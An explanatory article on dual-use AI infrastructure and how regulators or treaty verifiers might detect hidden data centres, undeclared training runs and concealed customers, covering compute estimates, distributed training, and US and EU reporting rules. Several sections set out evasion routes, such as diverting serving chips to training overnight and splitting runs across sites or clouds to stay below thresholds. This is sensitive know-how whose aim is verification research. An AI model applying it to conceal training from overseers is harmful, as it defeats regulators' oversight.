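# Dual-use AI infrastructure and the detection of hidden AI capability

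## What makes AI infrastructure dual-use

Dual-use AI infrastructure is computing equipment and services that businesses build for ordinary customers but that can also develop or run advanced AI for military or other restricted purposes. The term covers data centres, the computing time that cloud companies rent out, and the online interfaces through which AI companies sell access to their models. A verifier (a regulator, foreign state or treaty body that checks claims about a data centre) wants to know whether the site conceals undeclared work. The data centre's operator usually has an innocent explanation for the equipment, and it is usually true.

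In export control, "dual-use" describes items, including software and technology, that can serve both civilian and military purposes. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. Almost everything in an AI data centre fits the definition, but the brief found no widely accepted multilateral framework that explicitly listed advanced AI models, or the computing resources behind them, as dual-use.

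### Inside an AI data centre

The central component is the AI accelerator, a chip such as Nvidia's H100, designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. Fast memory beside each accelerator holds the numbers it is processing. Ordinary processors schedule the work, and a high-speed network lets thousands of accelerators share one job.

Data centres stack this equipment in racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack outside AI, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Air alone cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. Fans still remove some of the heat, and a reporter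 who toured a test hall in Virginia for Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) described the sound as "demented white noise". Power comes from the grid, gas turbines on the site, or both, with diesel generators as backup.

Epoch AI has catalogued 99 AI data centres whose computing equipment has a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. Data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so power consumption well below capacity is normal.

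### Training, inference and access

An AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. During training, the accelerators run examples through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the target, adjust each parameter slightly, and repeat. When many accelerators train one model, they must keep exchanging their adjustments, which is why they need the expensive network. Training also includes fine-tuning, which continues the process on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model based on scores for its own attempts.

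Inference means running a trained model. Accelerators load the model's fixed parameters, take in a prompt and generate an answer piece by piece. Engineers call it serving when a company does this for users.

A customer can use AI infrastructure without owning any hardware. One way is to rent accelerators from a cloud provider, as OpenAI did when it trained models on Microsoft's cloud. The renter chooses what software to run and so controls the computation. The other way is to use an application programming interface (API), through which the customer's program sends requests to the company that hosts the model and receives answers. The weights never leave the host, and the customer controls only the requests.

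A data centre can serve distant users with little added delay. According to Epoch AI, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. A data centre's location is therefore poor evidence of who uses it.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a count of FLOP measures the total computation in a piece of work. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. If 1,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100 at a number format common in training, the cluster's peak is

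1,000 × 10^15 = 10^18 FLOP/s.

A full day (86,400 seconds) at that speed would come to 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP. Real jobs achieve less because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

The largest systems are far more powerful than this example. Epoch AI puts the cluster that trained GPT-4 at about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and expects OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, to reach 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. It estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

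Fleets use different chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. To compare fleets, analysts convert each one into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 as two. The conversion leaves out memory and networking, so two fleets with the same count may be good at different things.

A compute threshold is an amount or speed of computation above which a duty or prohibition applies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses one for training. Thresholds appeal to regulators because computation can be counted, but they measure only quantity, so a customer-service model and a military targeting model that took the same amount of computation to train fall on the same side of the threshold.

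### The same machines for different work

Accelerators multiply large arrays of numbers, and many tasks reduce to that operation. The same chips can run a chatbot during the day and train a new model overnight. With different software, they can simulate the weather or help a military analyst sort satellite images. Several American universities have announced holdings of 100 to 300 H100 chips for academic research. The rest of the equipment is also general-purpose. The Centre for Future Generations points out that InfiniBand, a networking technology common in training clusters, also moves data in company databases.

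A single site can serve several uses, as did the data centre of the Russian internet company Yandex that drones hit in the town of Sasovo in autumn 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*, the site reportedly housed two machines that had trained the company's language model, YandexGPT. One of them is also in the Top500, a ranking based on the high-precision arithmetic typical of scientific simulation. The site also supported Yandex's commercial cloud, and after the strike users reported trouble with the company's email and payment services. The disruption reportedly also affected Russian Railways, the bank T-Bank, and the online retailers Ozon and Wildberries. The building stands on the former premises of a machine-tool factory whose owner supplies defence firms, and it remained unclear whether the drones were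 aimed at the factory or the computers.

Earlier that year, on 1 March, Iranian drones had struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) described this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. According to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that it aimed to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If the translation is accurate, the attackers had not established that role beforehand. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* also found it unclear how the war effort was using local data centres, if at all, since the military's cloud work may have run outside the Gulf. The strikes are known to have interrupted banking, taxis and food delivery. The legal forum Just Security examined when such a site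 counts as a lawful military objective, which depends on facts about its military use that were not available to outsiders.

AI infrastructure can be dual-use by default, serving several purposes without any deception by its operators. Armed forces buy commercial services, and the sellers often disclose it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta. Millennium Post reports that the American military used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, inside Palantir's Maven system to prioritise targets in Iran.

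Concealment begins when an operator or a customer falsifies, or deliberately withholds, something that a verifier or a provider is entitled to know. Much ordinary commercial secrecy falls short of that. Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often cannot tell who uses the computing power in a finished data centre. Companies have commercial reasons to keep customers' names private, so their silence about a tenant is weak evidence of concealment.

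### How far the comparison with nuclear material goes

Writers on AI governance cite nuclear technology as a precedent more often than any other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of this comparison, arguing that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the amount of computing power determines an AI system's capabilities much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield.

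The supply of advanced AI chips may be easier to control than the supply of dual-use nuclear goods, because fewer companies make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

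The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines several methods to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists inspections, cameras and motion detectors, environmental samples, satellite images, and accounts that follow material from production to storage. It credits these methods with exposing Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s. In principle, much of this system could be applied to AI, because chips have serial numbers, data centers are visible in satellite images, and inspectors can count server racks.

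Inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes. Accelerators have no physical property comparable to uranium's enrichment level, which indicates a good deal about the material's purpose. Most power reactors use fuel enriched below 5%, while weapons material is typically around 90%.

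The Soviet Union's SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 and allowed the SS-25. According to Help Net Security, inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. No comparable measurement distinguishes a military AI model from a civilian one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them, but judging what an AI system can do requires them to be as capable as the people who run it.

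Sastry and colleagues broadly support the nuclear analogy but also show its limits. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, where the processing happens, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. The input is data and the product is a set of model weights, which, unlike uranium, can be copied. Knowing how to design a weapon has often not been enough to build a bomb, because the fissile material is still missing. By contrast, someone who obtains released weights can skip the expensive training, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Chips also emit no radiation, so border detectors that might catch smuggled uranium would miss them.

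*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent and concludes that the analogy remains useful even where it fails, partly as a warning about which policies will not carry over. That seems right for detection, because the nuclear record gives some reason to think that states can count and locate hardware, but very little reason to think that they can determine its purpose.

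### Hidden facilities, hidden uses and hidden users

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. The verifier must account for the use of every data centre it knows about, and must also establish that nobody has data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it does not know about. Rented computing and APIs add a deception of another sort, in which a customer misleads the provider. Three things can therefore be concealed:

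- A **hidden facility** is a site with AI accelerators that the verifier does not know about. The evidence for one is physical or commercial, such as chips missing from the accounts, unexplained power demand, or cooling equipment beside an unremarkable building. Epoch AI considers the largest sites hard to hide because their cooling systems are visible from space. The argument loses force as sites get smaller.
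- A **hidden use** is undeclared work in a facility that the verifier does know about. A satellite image is of little help here, because the building is already on the list. The verifier has to learn what the chips are doing, from measurements, records or people.
- A **hidden user** is a customer whose identity or purpose is concealed from the provider of computing or model access. The operator may be entirely honest and still give the verifier a wrong account, having been deceived itself.

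*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that verifiers first locate the chips, then set aside sites too small for a large training run and check the rest. A serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a run that none could manage alone, and a size cut-off would exclude all of them from checks.

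Preventing one kind of concealment does not prevent the others. A complete register of the world's accelerators would rule out hidden facilities but would not identify any API customers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly notes that developers can rent capacity in another country, which defeats checks based on where chips are or where they were shipped. The kinds can also overlap. A front company that rents part of a declared data centre and trains a prohibited model there creates both a hidden user for the provider and a hidden use for the regulator.

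### Who does the detecting

States have the widest reach because their intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications, break into networks and use satellites without the operator's consent. But Baker and colleagues note that third parties find it hard to check the results, and that a government making an accusation may be unwilling to show its evidence.

Regulators work openly and within their own territory. The law may let them demand reports or send auditors, but much of their information comes from the operators themselves, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board insists that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. An international AI inspectorate, which so far exists mainly in proposals, would have only the access that states agreed to grant it. States would reasonably worry about what else inspectors might learn while counting chips.

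Cloud providers know who is paying, how many accelerators each customer rents and for how long. They can usually also collect telemetry, which includes readings of the chips' power, temperature and memory use, but they do not ordinarily inspect a customer's code or data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board compares their possible role to that of banks, which must verify customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Companies that sell model access through an API can see more of what customers are doing, because each request and answer passes through their systems, but they rarely have a reliable statement of what an answer will be used for. Both kinds of company would lose revenue by turning customers away.

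Outside researchers have no privileged access. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes starting with news, company announcements, social media posts and satellite imagery, then finding permits and disclosures, and finally using models to estimate a site's power, computing capacity and cost. Anyone can check this work, which is not usually true of intelligence agencies' estimates, but its coverage is limited. The 13 large American sites in the database that Epoch AI launched in late 2025 held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, some 15% of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Most of the rest were presumably doing ordinary work in places that no researcher had yet documented.

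## Estimating what a cluster could be used to build

An analyst can estimate how much training a cluster could do by multiplying four numbers:

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time = total FLOP.

Utilisation is the share of a cluster's peak speed that goes to useful arithmetic, and about 40% is a reasonable guess for a large, well-run training job.

For 10,000 H100-equivalents with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, the working speed is

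10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. Lawmakers have used both totals as compute thresholds.

A rule of thumb gives the size of model that these totals could train. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a common recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so 10^25 FLOP would train a model of roughly 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. The same cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so it could produce a serious model but could not keep up with the leading companies. Baker and colleagues limit their verification proposals to uses of thousands of high-end chips for several months. In 90 days, 5,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is similar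 to the amount in the example above.

A known site that serves customers could reach 10^25 FLOP sooner. Suppose it holds 100,000 H100-equivalents and the operator secretly moves 20% of them to training. Those 20,000 chips run at a combined 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 14 days, while the other 80,000 keep serving customers. Customers might notice slower answers at busy hours. But according to Epoch AI, data centres use only 60–80% of their power capacity on average, which suggests that many sites have some slack. Using 60,000 chips for training for eight hours each night would supply the same number of chip-hours.

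### How far the estimate can move

Numerical precision is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The 10^15 FLOP/s figure above is for 16-bit numbers. For the 10,000-chip cluster, the time to reach 10^25 FLOP varies as follows.

| Utilisation | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58 days | 29 days |
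| 30% | 39 days | 19 days |
| 40% | 29 days | 14 days |
| 50% | 23 days | 12 days |

The 8-bit column is optimistic because parts of the training calculation still need higher precision, and the time spent waiting does not shrink in proportion to the faster arithmetic. A plain FLOP total also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so an operator using lower precision reaches a threshold sooner without necessarily producing a better model.

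A verifier looking for the worst case needs to know the highest utilisation the operator could achieve, which may be well above typical utilisation. Baker and colleagues list estimating this maximum as an open research problem, even when the verifier knows the workload and the cluster's specifications.

The time also needs correcting, because chips break. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, a rate they chose arbitrarily. With 150,000 chips, a chip fails every three and a half minutes. A conventional run did useful work 72% of the time, or 88% if it could continue with fewer chips during repairs. With 1.2 million chips, these figures fell to 27% and 58%. The correction should be small for 10,000 chips, but an analyst who ignored it for a million would badly overestimate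 the time spent on useful work.

### From serving to training

At small scale, operators can easily switch the same chips between running models and training them. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues ran fine-tuning, image-model training and inference on H100s at a US national laboratory, with training jobs on up to 64 chips (*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, 2026). Whether an operator could do the same with 20,000 chips depends on how the site was built, and above all on its network.

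During serving, each copy of a model runs on its own group of chips, and the groups exchange little data. Pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, needs fast links between the groups, which a site built only for serving may lack.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a bandwidth limit that would hinder training large models but still allow serving them. Each group of, for example, 128 chips would have fast internal links but a very slow connection to everything outside. This would hardly affect serving text. If each of the 128 chips wrote 1,000 tokens a second, the group would send out only about 2 megabits per second, whereas the training updates for a large model run to many gigabytes. Such limits would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access for inspectors, who would not have to see the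 operator's code. A site that serves video would need a looser limit.

Compression makes a loose limit on connection speed less useful. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes a test in which eight chips shared the work of processing very long texts, which required them to exchange data constantly. Without compression, training a small model of 800 million parameters was more than 20 times slower over a 300-megabit connection than over a 100-gigabit network, and would have taken over 150 days. With compression, training over the slow connection was almost as fast as over the 100-gigabit network, and the model was no worse.

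Training also needs more memory than serving. Chips that serve a model hold its parameters, at one or two bytes each, plus some working data for each conversation. With the usual training method, they also hold the latest adjustments to the parameters and running averages of earlier adjustments, for a total of about 16 bytes per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes to serve, which fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. Training it takes about 1.1 terabytes, or fourteen chips. A large site can supply fourteen chips, and smaller sites can get by with fewer. Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a model of this size on as few as eight chips by moving part of the load into CPU memory and adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

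Storage is a weak barrier for text models, since a trillion tokens at four bytes each fill only four terabytes. Setting up the software mainly takes staff time. Training and serving require different programs, but open-source ones exist for both. Training also requires engineers who can keep thousands of chips synchronized.

A chip that physically could not train models would be a much firmer barrier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists inference-only chips among the technologies whose development should start early, so verifiers cannot rely on them yet. Some commercial chips are already much better at serving models than at training them. An analyst who converts those chips into H100-equivalents by peak speed alone will overstate what a site could train.

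Fine-tuning falls below most of these limits. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes turning a 72-billion-parameter model into a chat model using 14.8 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, this took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which 64 H100s could supply in three days. An estimate of a large site's capacity therefore cannot rule out fine-tuning on that scale.

### Reinforcement learning

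Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model must generate its attempts before they can be scored. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so if the chips train once on every generated token, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic.

Writing text can take up a much larger share of chip time than of computation, because chips that write text one piece at a time spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. For illustration, if writing ran at 5% utilisation and training at 40%, writing would take up 73% of the chip time, and more if the developer discarded some attempts. A developer can raise utilisation during writing considerably by processing many attempts together.

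In reinforcement learning, chips that only write attempts send back text and occasionally receive new parameters. They do not hold the full training state or exchange adjustments. For a 72-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, each delivery of new parameters is 144 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. Ordinary serving chips can therefore do much of the work, while a smaller cluster adjusts the model. Slow connections and limited memory could make pre-training impractical but may only delay reinforcement learning. A strict bandwidth limit would still be a serious obstacle, since at 2 megabits per second each delivery would take almost a week.

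### Training across separate sites

Conventional training works badly across distant sites because every site has to exchange adjustments to the model at every step, often every few seconds. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces this traffic by having each site train its own full copy of the model for many steps and then send only the net change in the parameters. A coordinating program combines these changes, applies the result to a shared model and sends the updated parameters back.

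In the 2026 version, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the coordinator divides the parameters into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step while the chips continue computing, without waiting for slow or broken sites. Douillard reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to a larger model. Lidin and colleagues trained their model with volunteers who could join or leave at any time, and they also give figures for INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet.

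| Run | Parameters | Connection between sites | Reported cost of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Internet | Chips computing 82.1% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 2–5 gigabits per second | About the same speed as a single site |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | 1 gigabit per second | "Negligible degradation" in how well the model learns |

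These figures measure different things. The 94.5% for Covenant-72B is the share of time spent computing, not the utilisation in the capacity formula. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute round, which on eight Nvidia B200 chips works out at roughly a quarter of peak speed. DiLoCoX's headline 357-fold speed-up is relative to conventional synchronisation, which is impractical over a slow connection. Qi and colleagues calculate that three clusters training a 100-billion-parameter model would have to move 533 gigabytes at each exchange. At 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take 1.18 hours and follow only about eight minutes of computing, so they compress the updates as well as sending them less often.

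Covenant-72B's reported connection speeds are hard to reconcile with its timings. Compression shrinks each update 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2, and each participant downloads 19 updates in a full round. At 500 megabits per second that would take ten minutes, but Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds for the entire exchange. The speed limits were probably in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times faster and similar to Google's.

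The loss in quality looks small at the sizes tested. Douillard gives average benchmark scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for conventional training. Conventional training across the same regions was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because a real large-scale project would arrange enough bandwidth in advance.

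The sites do not all need to have the same chips or be available all day. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google chips in one run. They also simulated a day-night cycle in which a run borrowed spare capacity. Quadrupling the chips for half of the work cut training time to 62% of the original, with no clear loss of quality. Google has an ordinary commercial reason to put idle chips to use, but an operator could use the same technique to train on the unused part of a serving fleet.

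These runs are still far from the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a run would need about 20 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 1,000 times as much to match the estimate for Grok 4. Larger models would also need more bandwidth. In Google's simulation, eight sites training a 5-billion-parameter model needed 0.84 gigabits per second to stay busy 95% of the time, compared with 198 for conventional training. If traffic grows in proportion to the model, a trillion-parameter model would need about 170 gigabits per second, or 34 if each step took five seconds instead of one. A cloud company can buy such connections, but they are not ordinary internet lines, and buying them leaves records.

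### Rules that count one building at a time

A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents needs 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Four such sites working together, with a 10% loss from distance, need 16 days. A cut-off based on the size of each site would miss the combination, which is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over looking for secret data centres.

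Rented computing raises the same difficulty. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a customer divides one training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a job large enough to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Splitting the run makes training less efficient and requires extra engineering, but providers would probably have to share information to detect the full run.

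*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for an effective training threshold: dangerous models must require large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. Distributed training threatens the first condition. Capping the memory of unmonitored clusters could counter DiLoCo-style methods, because each site holds a full copy of the model and its training state, which would be about 1.2 terabytes for Covenant-72B. The cap would have to include CPU memory, since operators can move part of the training state there.

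Governments could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, but they would then inspect many more innocent operators. Asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers seems less promising, because the transfers are infrequent and, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a determined operator could probably disguise their pattern.

Mueller takes the most sceptical position, arguing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all such infrastructure. The training runs demonstrated so far do not support this, because they used well-connected groups of expensive chips that someone had to buy and house. They do show that a regulatory threshold should apply to all the chips working on the same model, wherever they are, rather than to each building.

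### What serving capacity can add

A site can add to an organisation's capabilities without a large training run, for example by generating training data for another model. Generating a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 H100-equivalents at 5% utilisation would finish in a little over three days. Developers already train on synthetic data, although sometimes in small amounts. Synthetic web text made up about 20% of the 14.2 billion tokens in Covenant-72B's final pre-training phase. The value of the generated tokens depends on their quality and on whether anyone can filter out the mistakes.

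Serving capacity also allows a model to reason for longer. If it writes 100 times as much intermediate working before answering, it uses at least 100 times as much computation with the same parameters. An operator with spare chips can do this on problems where a shorter attempt fails, and a limit on training would not cover the extra computation.

Many copies can also work in parallel. On the same assumptions, one chip generates about 360 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, and 20,000 chips generate about 7 million. If each AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) generates 50 tokens per second, the 20,000 chips could run roughly 140,000 agents at once. A model ten times larger would allow about 14,000, and reading long documents would reduce both numbers. The agents would be most useful for work whose results are easy to check, such as searching software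 for flaws. They would help less where they repeat one another's mistakes or where each step depends on the last.

A military may use a cluster only to serve models, as in the American military's reported use of Claude. A verifier who checks only whether a site could train a large model would miss this use.

### Whether capacity overstates capability

One objection to all these estimates is that an operator also needs good data, capable staff and effective algorithms. Without them, a cluster that could perform 10^25 FLOP might produce a mediocre model or none at all. The models that Lidin and colleagues compared allow a rough test of this objection. The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, and its training compute, calculated with the six-operations rule.

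| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
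| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Psyche Consilience supports the objection, because it used more than three times as much computation as LLaMA-2-7B and scored no better than chance. But Covenant-72B slightly outscored LLaMA-2-70B with little more than half the computation, so an estimate based on the older model would have understated what the hardware could do. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, and the models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. Six models and one exam are limited evidence, but they suggest that computation is a loose guide to capability and that estimates based on it can be too high or too low.

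The objection applies most strongly to an inexperienced operator and less to a state or a large AI company, which can hire staff, collect data and start from published methods. An operator that starts from released weights also benefits from much of the data and expertise that went into them.

Capacity estimates are better at ruling out a training run than at showing that one is taking place. A hundred H100-equivalents running for a year at 40% utilisation supply about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so they cannot complete a 10^25 FLOP run in that time without compute from other sites. At the same utilisation, 20,000 chips could complete the run within weeks, but other evidence is needed to determine whether the operator is doing so.

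## What operators must disclose, and what the disclosures leave out

Disclosure laws partly determine what counts as concealment. If a rule requires an operator to report a training run, failing to report it is a violation, and a verifier can act on that without first proving what the run was for. Mandatory reports also put the operator's figures on record for the verifier to compare with other evidence.

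Governments have variously based reporting duties on the computation that goes into a model, the speed of a cluster, the electricity a site uses, and the company's revenue. A regulator that asks only about models or only about the buildings developers use may never learn about the other.

### The American rule on models and clusters

The United States briefly required reporting on both models and clusters. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

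Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster was large if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in 29 days. A cluster half that size would be exempt from the cluster rule but would still reach the model threshold in 58 days.

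The duty to disclose clusters was the more useful of the two for detection because it applied to hardware before anyone had decided how to use it. An operator could not avoid the duty by describing the site as a commercial cloud.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version (Federal Register, 2024). Companies above either threshold would have had to email the bureau every quarter with their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time.

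The proposal dropped the requirement that all the machines in a cluster be in one data centre, so neighbouring buildings with fast enough links might have counted as one cluster. But it also raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Google's distributed training run used connections of 2–5 gigabits per second between regions, so sites linked that way would still have counted separately.

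The topics that the bureau's questions had to cover were all about models: training plans, ownership of the weights, security and safety test results. The list omitted a cluster's location and computing power, which the order had specifically required, although the bureau could have added them.

The proposal was more of an industrial survey than a search for hidden computing. The bureau wanted to know which models American defence companies could use, how reliable those models were and what adversaries might do with similar ones. The proposal's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, allows the government to inspect records and premises, but the proposal relied on companies' own answers and included no inspection programme. The answers would have been confidential.

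None of this is in force. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, so the proposed rule no longer had an order to carry out. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule's entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as never finalised.

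Its successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), has no compute threshold. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

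A capability test is in some ways a better trigger than a FLOP total, since the government is worried about capability. But someone has to submit the model for testing. A company that trains a model in secret will not volunteer it, and the order does not require the company to report the cluster.

### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act sets its training threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission. This applies to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based or the training takes place.

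Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins, because companies have to allocate the computing in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider should keep checking the total, because later fine-tuning by the same company counts towards the same model. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and calling the further training a new model.

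The notification gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider calculated it. Neither identifies a data centre. The technical documentation that providers must keep covers training time and energy consumption, and the Commission can ask to see it. With those two figures an analyst could estimate roughly how many chips the run used, but not where they were.

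Outsiders see much less. The Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The list covers only models, so it would not help anyone find a site.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Fines run to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office intends to start with technical discussions with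 providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the "first tool of choice", and to use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

The Commission has considerable powers over providers it knows about. If a provider fails to notify it, the Commission can still designate the model on its own initiative, but only once it knows the model exists.

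Some models may also fall outside the Act altogether, most clearly those that never reach the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research and development, and a recital to the Act makes a further exception for some purely internal uses. A company that trains a large model and keeps it to itself would therefore have at least an argument for not notifying, though lawyers would have to judge how strong it is.

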